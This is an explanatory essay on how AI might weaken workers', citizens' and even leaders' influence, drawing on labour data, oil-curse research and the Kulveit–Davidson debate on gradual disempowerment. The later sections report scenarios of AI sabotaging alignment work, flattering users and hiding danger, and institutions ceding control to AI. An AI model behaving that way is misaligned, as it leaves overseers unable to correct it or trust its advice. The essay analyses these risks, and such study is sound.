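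Spending on AI hardware has had less direct effect on these figures than its size suggests. Net American imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server is counted as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American output. The effect on the labour share would come later, when the owners sell what the servers produce. Daco expects concentrated gains to keep pushing the share down and told Roytburg that it could fall below 50 percent, and Restrepo's model sets no lower limit on it.

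The share of income going to workers has fallen outside the United States too. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that the global share fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat, just as chatbots came into wide use. Two years is too short to prove much, but the flat share is no evidence that AI was already moving income from workers to owners worldwide.

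### Employment and young workers

American employers haven't shed workers in large numbers. Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported in December that weekly claims for unemployment benefit had dropped to their lowest in decades. The job market weakened in 2025, but Barr saw it stabilising by February 2026 (*What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, 2026).

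Benefit claims mostly record people who lose jobs, though. A company that stops recruiting graduates can reduce its staff for years without laying anyone off, and researchers have found the clearest sign of an effect in entry-level employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a November 2025 Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company (cited in Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). It found that since the release of ChatGPT, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other work. Older workers and people in jobs with little exposure saw no such change.

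Because the 16 percent decline is relative, it would be the same whether young people's employment fell from 100 to 84 in exposed jobs and held steady elsewhere, or stayed at 100 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 119 elsewhere.

A general downturn is unlikely to explain the finding, because the researchers controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm. It is harder to rule out a change that specifically affected junior staff in exposed occupations. Technology companies, for instance, hired heavily in 2022 and may have corrected by taking on fewer beginners. The finding also covers only a four-year age range in some occupations, so even if AI caused all of it, the effect on total pay would be too small to explain much of the fall in the labour share.

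By contrast, a Danish study found that using chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a couple of percent.

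Both studies could be right. If AI reduces the hiring of beginners across a whole profession, even at firms that barely use it, comparing users with non-users will miss the effect. Denmark and the United States also differ in how easily employers can cut staff. Both studies use data from before 2026, so neither covers the agents that companies have adopted this year.

Tests of what AI can do give reasons to expect larger effects, though their results differed sharply as recently as this spring. Tawil describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that take an average of seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. On a different test, made up of freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system matched human quality on only about 4 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since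 released much stronger models. Employers can need years to reorganise around a tool that already works, so employment figures will tend to lag behind test scores.

### From doing the work to supervising it

The work may change for people who keep their jobs. For an April 2026 report, a working group on generative AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers involved in the AI applications the group examined spent more of their effort supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand. The group found no consistent pattern in whether the work then required more or less skill.

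This could look like a gain in decision power, since a supervisor has authority that a machine operator lacks, but two things could cancel that gain.

A company can move its entire workforce into supervision and still become less dependent on its workers if it needs fewer of them. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one person to watch them. Productivity rises, and the remaining employee has in a sense been promoted. But four cashiers could close the tills by walking out, while the shop could probably find a substitute for one attendant the same day. The MIT finding covers the duties of people the companies employ, not how many they would have employed otherwise.

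The other question is whether supervisors have real as well as formal authority. EconoTimes cites an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who worry that constant approval requests make people less attentive and that long reliance on automation erodes the skills needed to supervise.

### Measuring influence directly

Income is a poor measure of influence, and the labour share doesn't show which workers receive the income, because it counts a chief executive's bonus as well as a cleaner's wage.

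Savings affect workers' leverage, because people who refuse work need money to live on. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 31 percent of respondents in 2025 lacked the cash to cover an emergency expense of $500. Profits won't make up for lost wages for most of them, since the bottom half of American households own about 2 percent of the country's wealth and the top tenth own nearly three quarters. For people with so little capital, a falling labour share means less income and probably less ability to hold out in a dispute.

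Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the loss of human influence more directly. According to EconoTimes, they would measure AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and how much governments and courts use it to make policy and handle cases.

AI's share of output could be misleading, though it would be the easiest measure to calculate. National accounts record what a hospital sells, but they don't separate out the contribution of an AI system working inside it. Spending on a task also shrinks when AI makes it very cheap and people don't want much more of it. AI could therefore do most of an economy's thinking while accounting for a modest part of its income, and a government watching only that share would see little cause for alarm.

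Corporate decisions are more direct evidence of who holds decision power than income and employment data, but they are much harder to count. Suppose a board approves 200 investments in a year, all recommended by an AI system, and the directors changed three. A count based on signatures would attribute all 200 decisions to the directors, while a count based on whose proposals were adopted unchanged would attribute 197 to the AI system. Even the second count is ambiguous, because directors who change little may have stopped thinking or may be getting excellent advice. One way to tell would be to slip in some bad recommendations and see how many the directors catch.

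Kulveit and colleagues don't say how high any of these measures would have to be before a government should act, or how the government would know that its actions had worked.

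## Why governments may need citizens less

People who have lost leverage over their employers may still have some over their government, because it depends on them too. Most tax revenue comes from people's work, and governments need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. AI could reduce this dependence. A government that can manage without its citizens has less reason to educate them, consult them or respect their rights, though it might still do so. The closest precedent is oil money, which seems to have helped dictators stay in power but has done little visible harm to established democracies.

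### Taxes on work

In the 2024 fiscal year, about half of the US federal government's revenue came from individual income tax and roughly 35 percent from payroll taxes. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but most of the revenue comes from taxing work. A state funded this way collects more tax when its citizens become more productive, so good schools and honest courts partly pay for themselves.

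Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which workers earn 55 and the remaining 45 is profit. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 16.5 and a 15 percent tax on profits raises about 6.8, so wages provide 71 percent of tax revenue. AI then quadruples output to 400, while the labour share falls to 15 percent. Workers now earn 60 and pay 18 in tax, slightly more than before, but the tax on profits raises 51. Wages now provide only 26 percent of revenue, although tax rates have not changed. Even if every worker refused to pay, the government would still collect more than twice its original revenue.

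The government would still depend on the companies that own the AI. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) follow earlier scholars in arguing that rulers accept limits on their power in exchange for revenue from people who could otherwise hide their wealth or move it abroad. If a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue, they would be the ones bargaining with the government.

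### Soldiers, police and officials

A government puts itself at risk if it antagonises its own security forces or the part of the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues point out that angry soldiers can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do it. The threat of an uprising has restrained even dictators.

AI could remove this restraint in stages. Surveillance software lets fewer people watch a whole population. Forecasts of unrest let a government send police before a crowd gathers. Autonomous drones and vehicles could then replace many of the officers who would have to face the crowd. Suppose controlling a capital city takes 50,000 police officers. Many will have friends among the protesters, and the government may fall if a third of the officers refuse to act. If 500 people operating machines could do the same job, a ruler could choose them for their loyalty and pay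 them extravagantly. No government can do this yet, but even partial automation would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters.

Weapons have changed who holds power before. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites an ancient example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were highly effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later let states arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

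Mass armies may have helped ordinary people win political rights in modern times too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for soldiers, taxes and labour. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 fits this account. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war, while barring many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

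Military service can't fully explain why voting rights expanded, though. Britain had already extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription. The 1918 act also gave the vote to many women over 30, who had not fought. The Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army but no free elections. A government that needs soldiers has a reason to grant rights, but it may find other ways to get people to fight.

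Officials are probably easier to replace than soldiers, since they already do much of their work on computers. An AI system might begin by sorting benefit claims, then recommend decisions, and eventually decide routine cases while people handle appeals. Citizens could benefit considerably, and Kulveit and colleagues expect faster services and less petty corruption. They also note that AI systems, if the government controls them, don't build power bases of their own or object on grounds of conscience. But this means they also wouldn't delay an unjust order or warn a journalist about it, as a human official might.

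States also need ordinary people to cooperate. A tax office that can audit only a few returns relies on most people to pay honestly. If software could check every transaction, the government would have less to lose by treating taxpayers badly.

### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, and perhaps the second. Governments and companies would then invest in AI instead, and most people would lose both their income and the means to demand a share. Drago and Laine named this after the "resource curse" that economists see in countries that are rich in oil or minerals but whose people stay poor.

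Jobs that need a person can still lose their funding. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but a state that gets nothing back from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Any job that depends on public money or on other workers' spare income faces the same problem.

Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign that the curse had begun if rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, in 2022. The figure for the United States was 6.5 percent, according to Drago's earlier essay *The Intelligence Curse*, which grew into the series of the same name.

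They expect the AI version of the resource curse to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, but AI could do that work too.

People in autocracies with similar oil wealth can live very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most of the population remained in abject poverty. Omanis had become far healthier and received better public services, but the sultan still decided what the state provided.

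The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt and otherwise keep the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because a ruler who has bought off the public can return to repression later, and surveillance and armed drones might make revolt hopeless. Their case against relying on welfare under autocracy therefore depends more on automated force than on where the tax money comes from.

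### What oil did to democracy

Many political scientists have tested whether oil money makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. After allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier score, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later. He estimated that a country with fuel exports worth 46 percent of GDP, Kuwait's level in the mid-1990s, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country with none.

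Ross proposed three explanations for why oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, and each has a counterpart in AI. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say. It also pays for larger security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without producing the educated, specialised workers whose skills give them bargaining power against elites. AI might go further, since it could take bargaining power away from specialised workers who already have it.

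But oil may not cause the pattern. Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a statistical model can miss some of them. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo supported this objection with data going back to 1800. Using fixed effects, they found no sign that oil and mineral wealth made countries less democratic. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on such resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

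Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s, but a pronounced curse from about 1980, even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 countries because it includes no comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but other states made much larger gains.

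They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers suddenly had large incomes of their own. Oil therefore seems to have strengthened dictators only after states could collect the profits.

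AI could follow either pattern. If foreign companies keep the profits, many governments will lose taxes on wages without gaining a windfall, and they will still need whatever their citizens can pay. The comparison with oil states fits best where a government owns AI companies or can tax them heavily. Plans to pay everyone an income out of such taxes could therefore make governments less dependent on their citizens.

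Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled earlier results and found a meaningful negative link that varied a lot between regions and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. In Latin America the link even seems to be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, in the Journal of International Affairs, cites research by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. A new source of state income evidently doesn't affect democracy the same way in every country.

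### Why Norway stayed democratic

The political effect of oil and mineral wealth may depend largely on what kind of government a country had when the wealth arrived. Wiens and colleagues examined 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and estimated the effect on dictatorships and democracies separately. Greater dependence on oil and minerals made a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, and this effect built up over time. Resource dependence did not appreciably affect whether a democracy survived.

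In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) reached a similar result with a different method. They compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not had an oil shock. After oil discoveries peaked, the 12 countries' democracy scores were on average 8 percent lower than those of their comparison groups. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

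Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, decades before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised them. Norwegians could therefore decide through elections how to use the oil money, and they saved much of it in a public fund. A dictator who finds oil controls the money alone and can use it to keep anyone else from gaining a say.

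This is good news for countries that are already democratic, and it gives other countries a reason to build strong institutions before AI profits arrive. But no established democracy has yet faced anything like full automation. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, against Kuwait's 46 percent, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norwegians also still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. Wiens and colleagues' other examples of democracies, Canada, Britain and the United States, depend on oil even less. These cases are evidence that democracies can absorb a windfall while they still need their people, but not of what would happen if they stopped needing them.

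### Why elites extended the vote

One influential theory traces strong institutions to elites' fear of revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because promises could not have calmed the threat of revolution. In Britain, tax revenue rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded them and Simon Johnson its economics prize for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

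The elite's promises to pay the poor fail because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten. In that year the elite offer them 40, but everybody knows the payments will stop once the danger passes, so the offer averages about 4 a year. If a revolution would bring the poor a permanent 20 a year, they will reject the offer. The vote is worth more to them because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, temporary payments would average 36 a year, and they might accept them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

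In that model, the elite can only pay citizens or share power with them. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, adds repression, which elites prefer when it costs them less than reform. AI could change that comparison by making police cheaper and strikes less harmful. In the invented example below, the elite have an income of 100, a revolution would cost them all of it, and extending the vote would cost them 40 in taxes.

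| Who does the policing and the work | Cost of the security forces | Output lost to strikes | Total cost of repression | Cheaper option for the elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 25 | 35 | 60 | Extend the vote |
| Machines police, people work | 10 | 35 | 45 | Extend the vote |
| People police, machines work | 25 | 5 | 30 | Repress |
| Machines do both | 10 | 5 | 15 | Repress |

In this example, workers can still do 35 worth of damage by staying at home, so cheaper policing alone doesn't make the elite choose repression. Once strikes become harmless, the elite choose repression even with human police. If human police instead cost 45 and strikes did 15 worth of damage, automating the police alone would lead to repression, and automating the work alone would not. People who still do bottleneck work could therefore protect everyone's rights for some time, if they are willing to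 strike for others and repression isn't too cheap.

A richer elite can afford to be more generous, but it also has more to lose by extending the vote. If AI raises the elite's income from 100 to 400 and voters would still tax away 40 percent of it, the cost of extending the vote rises from 40 to 160. A fixed payment of 40 would take only a tenth of the elite's new income. An elite that wanted calm might therefore pay people well and keep all the power, much as Oman's rulers did. If a revolt could never succeed, the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would not give people money or the vote.

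There are other explanations for why elites extended the vote. Their values may have changed, one faction may have wanted new supporters against another, or the middle class may have pushed for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason that poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If they are wrong, political rights depend less on people's ability to cause unrest, and automation endangers those rights less.

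### Rights that outlast economic need

Most adults in rich countries already have the vote, and keeping it may be easier than winning it was. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites can't take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have organised political parties. Politicians who owe their jobs to elections also have reasons to keep holding elections, and a government that cancelled one could expect resistance from judges, officials and rivals in its own party.

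Pensioners show that people can have political power without doing economically necessary work. Most have left their jobs, few could serve as soldiers, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet nobody seriously proposes taking away their vote, and governments court them. Britain, for example, raises its state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Its pensioners won this without threatening to strike, because they vote in large numbers and parties compete for their support.

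It is less clear how far this example extends. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers love them, expect to grow old themselves and would be furious if a government mistreated them. Pensioners also earned their claims by working, which helps make them seem fair. A society in which hardly anyone works would have to rely on the vote and habits of fairness alone. Those habits may be strong, but nobody has observed them under such conditions.

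Drago and Laine concede that incentives don't determine everything, and that cultures and institutions change very slowly. But they expect incentives to prevail in the long run because states compete. Industrial countries that educated and freed their people became richer and stronger than those that did not, so rivals had reason to copy them. If AI breaks that link, a democracy that spends heavily on its citizens could fall behind a dictatorship that spends the same money on data centres and weapons. How quickly this would happen depends on the share of a rich economy's output needed to keep people comfortable, which might be very small.

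Court rulings and election results also need someone to enforce them. When a court rules against a president, or a president loses an election, the result holds partly because soldiers and police would refuse to help the president ignore it. If machines replaced those soldiers and police, enforcement would depend on whose orders the machines accepted and who could switch them off. Machines that always obeyed the president would be more dangerous in that situation than soldiers who might refuse.

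## Whether people can lose influence when no AI tries to take it

A president whose machines always obey still has decision power, and so do the owners of the companies that build the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even presidents and owners could end up with little say without any AI system trying to take power from them. Their argument is coherent, but it has much less support than the claim that most people could lose influence to a few. Whether Kulveit and colleagues are right depends mainly on how much firms and states gain by keeping people out of decisions, and on whose wishes the AI systems of those firms and states follow.

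### Why competition rewards delegation

Checking an AI system's decisions takes time and money. A company that lets its AI decide alone saves both, and if the AI makes few mistakes, the company can outgrow a rival whose managers approve every decision. Suppose two companies start with half a market each and reinvest what they earn. The one that delegates to its AI grows 20 percent a year, and the supervised one grows 15 percent. The supervised company's share falls to 30 percent after 20 years and to 11 percent after 50. Its managers still run it and may live very well, but they control a shrinking part of the economy.

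If supervision reduced growth by only half a percentage point, though, the supervised company would still have 45 percent of the market after 50 years. It might even gain market share if its managers caught expensive mistakes. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Tom Davidson complains that it is too abstract for anyone to judge how strong the pressure would be. When he considers concrete cases, such as an economy that stops growing food, the pressure doesn't seem strong to him.

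The pressure to let AI make decisions is probably strongest in war, where a slow decision can be fatal. Even some people who favour human control make exceptions there. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). An adversary who reasons the same way will deploy them too.

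Delegation is also hard to undo. After an insurer's AI has set every premium for ten years, the actuaries may have retired, their successors may never have priced a policy, and the AI may have revised its method so often that no manual describes it. The board could still switch the AI off, but the company would then have no way to set prices. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board would have almost no chance of being informed, so it would approve what the AI proposes. The insurer could keep some actuaries in practice, but it would be paying for skills it rarely used while its rivals avoided that expense.

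The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears the same loss of knowledge across whole societies. He expects that within five to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). This could happen without anyone taking these fields away from them.

### How AI could change what people want

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose influence through culture. If AI produces most of what people read, watch and talk to, it will shape their opinions and desires. People might then vote and spend freely, and still choose to hand over more control because they have come to think it is right.

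Davidson fully accepts one part of this argument. Until now, a culture that made its members unable to work or raise children tended to lose out to other cultures. Once machines do the work, a society can adopt ideas that ruin its people and still be as rich and well armed as before.

Davidson doubts that such ideas would win, because people would still be the customers. He expects that people who spend their days on addictive AI entertainment will visibly do badly, while those who choose better will gain money and status, and others will copy them. Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He also argued that influence doesn't require money, and gave the example of anonymous political accounts on X run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no wealth. He thinks these accounts influence Elon Musk's views, although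 Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

Davidson answered that people would keep control of culture because they would own the AI systems that make it. But owners often don't care how their products affect an audience. Another commenter pointed out that people already publish clickbait for money, and that a company with thousands of shareholders could run AI accounts for the same purpose without any shareholder choosing what the accounts post.

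How much this matters depends on whether good alternatives can keep an audience. Another commenter on Davidson's post noted that the French court read Voltaire, even though he mocked aristocrats, because hardly any writer who flattered them was as funny. AI could make wit abundant. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1 percent of the AI systems producing content, their material might still be nearly as entertaining as the other 99 percent, and people could choose what they found more appealing. That is a good reply to the fear that people will have nothing else to watch, but it helps less if AI content changes what they find appealing.

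Davidson also expects culture to change more slowly than the argument requires, because radical change often happens only after an older generation dies, and people may soon live much longer. One of his critics replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch with the people who make the culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect almost everyone to lose influence in this way.

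### Owners, leaders and honest advice

Davidson's main objection is that if machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the income still goes to the machines' owners, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the economy to keep their share of it.

AI systems could become rich only if the law let them earn and keep money. Even then, Davidson expects competition to keep them poor. If an AI system earned more than its computing costs, people would run more copies until the pay only just covered those costs. Governments could tax away more than half of anything left over. A critic objected that some companies earn lasting profits despite competition, because their customers are tied to them or because their size makes them cheaper to run. An AI-run company could also buy more computing for itself and record the purchase as a business expense,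 which would be hard to tax. Davidson found that possibility interesting, but he still expects most spare income to belong to people.

That income might go to very few people. Davidson thinks the argument points strongly towards power concentrating among owners, executives and officials. This may be easier to reverse than everyone losing influence, because a powerful group can change its mind, split into factions or lose power to a revolt. If everyone has lost influence, people might be unable to change course even if they all wanted to.

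Davidson sees no convincing reason why the most powerful people would let that happen. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a few dozen people would have to agree on limits. He thinks they would face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side can gain by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating.

Suppose two governments can each keep people in command of their armies or automate them entirely. If both hold back, each gets 3 a year, and if both automate, each gets 1. A government that automates alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Each plans to hold back until the other cheats and then to automate for good. If a government values every year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

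3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This holds when *δ* is at least 0.5, so leaders who care moderately about the future could keep the bargain. But if a government can cheat for two years before the other notices, *δ* must be at least 0.71. And if automating first wins a war outright, the loser can't retaliate, and the bargain may fail however patient both governments are.

Davidson adds that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time. But political leaders often appoint bad advisers and listen to them when better ones are available, as one critic pointed out. Davidson conceded that AI advisers might warn adequately of mass death but not of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. Leaders may also hear the warning and go ahead anyway. A co-author of the paper imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.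 Others would then have to accept similar deals to avoid falling behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson thinks everyone could lose influence even after developers solve the technical problem of alignment, but that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His ratio is a guess, and he doesn't give the absolute size of these risks. If he put the more likely dangers at 20 percent, the ratio would imply 2 percent, which would still be alarming. The paper's co-author objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his post in response.

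Economic dependence matters for the other dangers too. Terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and one reason may be that they needed them. A misaligned AI system or a small ruling group could do more harm if most people's work were no longer needed. Davidson may be right that everyone losing influence is the least likely outcome, but people's declining economic importance would still make the likelier outcomes worse.

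He also suggests waiting, because gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened and people could then respond with better evidence and more capable AI. Waiting is reasonable for research, which is hard to do well before the systems exist. It is riskier for political protections, because by then people may no longer have the leverage to demand them.

### Whose orders institutional AI follows

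Much of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. In his replies under the same post, Kulveit says everyone could lose influence even if each AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that the danger disappears if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment once AI meets even the first, weaker standard.

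Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution. He argues that leaders often serve their organisation more than it serves them, and that an organisation can replace a chief executive who keeps acting against its interests. He therefore rejects the view that a state or large company is a tool in the hands of a few dozen people.

Kulveit describes two possibilities for a government's AI. If it serves the American state in general, no particular person really controls it, and officials end up approving what it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to fight. Everyone is therefore most likely to accept the first arrangement, even though it leaves nobody in charge.

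Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also said that an AI that really serves the state should pursue the state's stated purposes, which include protecting its people. Both objections are fair, but goals are hard to change in a large government. Suppose a benefits agency's AI must minimise wrongful payments. A minister who thinks it has become too harsh needs the agreement of the treasury, the auditors and perhaps parliament, and each of them asks its own AI about the cost. Every system may answer honestly from its institution's point of view, and the change may still fail. Human civil servants can block a minister in much the same way. The difference AI makes depends on how much less she could do about it if she no longer understood the system or no longer had people who could run the agency without it.

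Kulveit thinks legal ownership can also carry little real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had considerable say over the duties and could spend the money. The present king can do neither, though the department still bears his title. Income from AI companies could likewise belong to their owners in name while others decided how it was earned and used.

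Property also needs a state to protect it. Davidson replied that the state already provides all of this protection, so he didn't see what would change. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf answered that wages limit the harm from losing property, because a worker who loses her savings can earn again, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. The commenter also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so this barrier can change quickly.

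### How kings lost their power

Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal authority can survive for centuries after real authority has gone. Readers of Davidson's post disputed whether the history supports Kulveit. One pointed out that this history was violent. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament, and the French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. On that reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others.

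The same reader thought persuasion also mattered. Most of the best writers and philosophers were commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read their arguments for popular government sometimes came to agree with them. AI that produces the most persuasive culture might have a similar effect on people. Another commenter stressed that medieval kings were useful to their nobles because a royal court could settle the nobles' disputes without bloodshed. Once kings gained real power, the nobles had less reason to want them.

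The example shows that a title doesn't guarantee control. It gives little support to the idea that people can lose power when nobody is trying to take it, because parliaments, generals and rebels fought for the kings' power. Kulveit needs examples in which one group of people lost control without another gaining it. Large bureaucracies that ministers can't steer may be a closer example, though their officials are still human.

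### Davidson's strongest case against himself

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the argument he doubts. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of others adapting their systems, and rival blocs in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. In this scenario, the AI doesn't seek power, but it serves people imperfectly, and whoever deploys it gains a large advantage.

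People who profit from this AI adopt beliefs that justify using it. They decide that AI deserves to pursue its own projects, or that the distant future isn't their concern. They prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies stop improving the honest ones. Some people who see what is happening are reluctant to deploy AI or found AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. In the end, anyone who wants to stay competitive must use systems that do a little of what their users want and spend more than 99 percent of their effort on something else.

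Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop this loss of influence, and they might hate one another. They would also have little personal reason to act, because they wouldn't expect to die. Countries couldn't verify an agreement either. One country's AI can confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise only by inspecting its training data and code, but the other country won't allow an inspection by a system it can't verify.

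Davidson then drops the assumption that alignment is imperfect. In this version, developers know how to make AI honest and loyal to its users, but they don't sell it because honest answers embarrass the developers and annoy customers. Eventually even the companies' leaders have nobody to correct them. A careful minority could still have AI invest for them and keep their share of wealth, perhaps less than 1 percent, but they would lose any say in how everyone else's wealth was used.

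He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it. Customers can check many of an AI system's answers, so developers have to make those answers truthful, and that truthfulness may carry over to answers customers can't check. Employees would also want honest systems for their own use. Kulveit's co-author thinks the problem is instead that a safe system may perform so much worse that companies won't use it, even when they know how to build it.

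Davidson also questions whether imperfect alignment would last. Developers could use millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, to improve alignment. Their help would shrink the problem, but if they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be AI that seeks power, which is a different problem. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is imperfectly aligned but not seeking power, and that period could end within a few years unless competition prolongs it.

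### Cowen's checks and balances

The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced for other reasons. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when people were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, since people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, for very small sums. He also points out that any individual is already helpless against a united society, yet societies almost never unite against someone who has committed no crime. He sees no reason for AI systems in China and America to unite against humanity either, and predicts "checks and balances forever".

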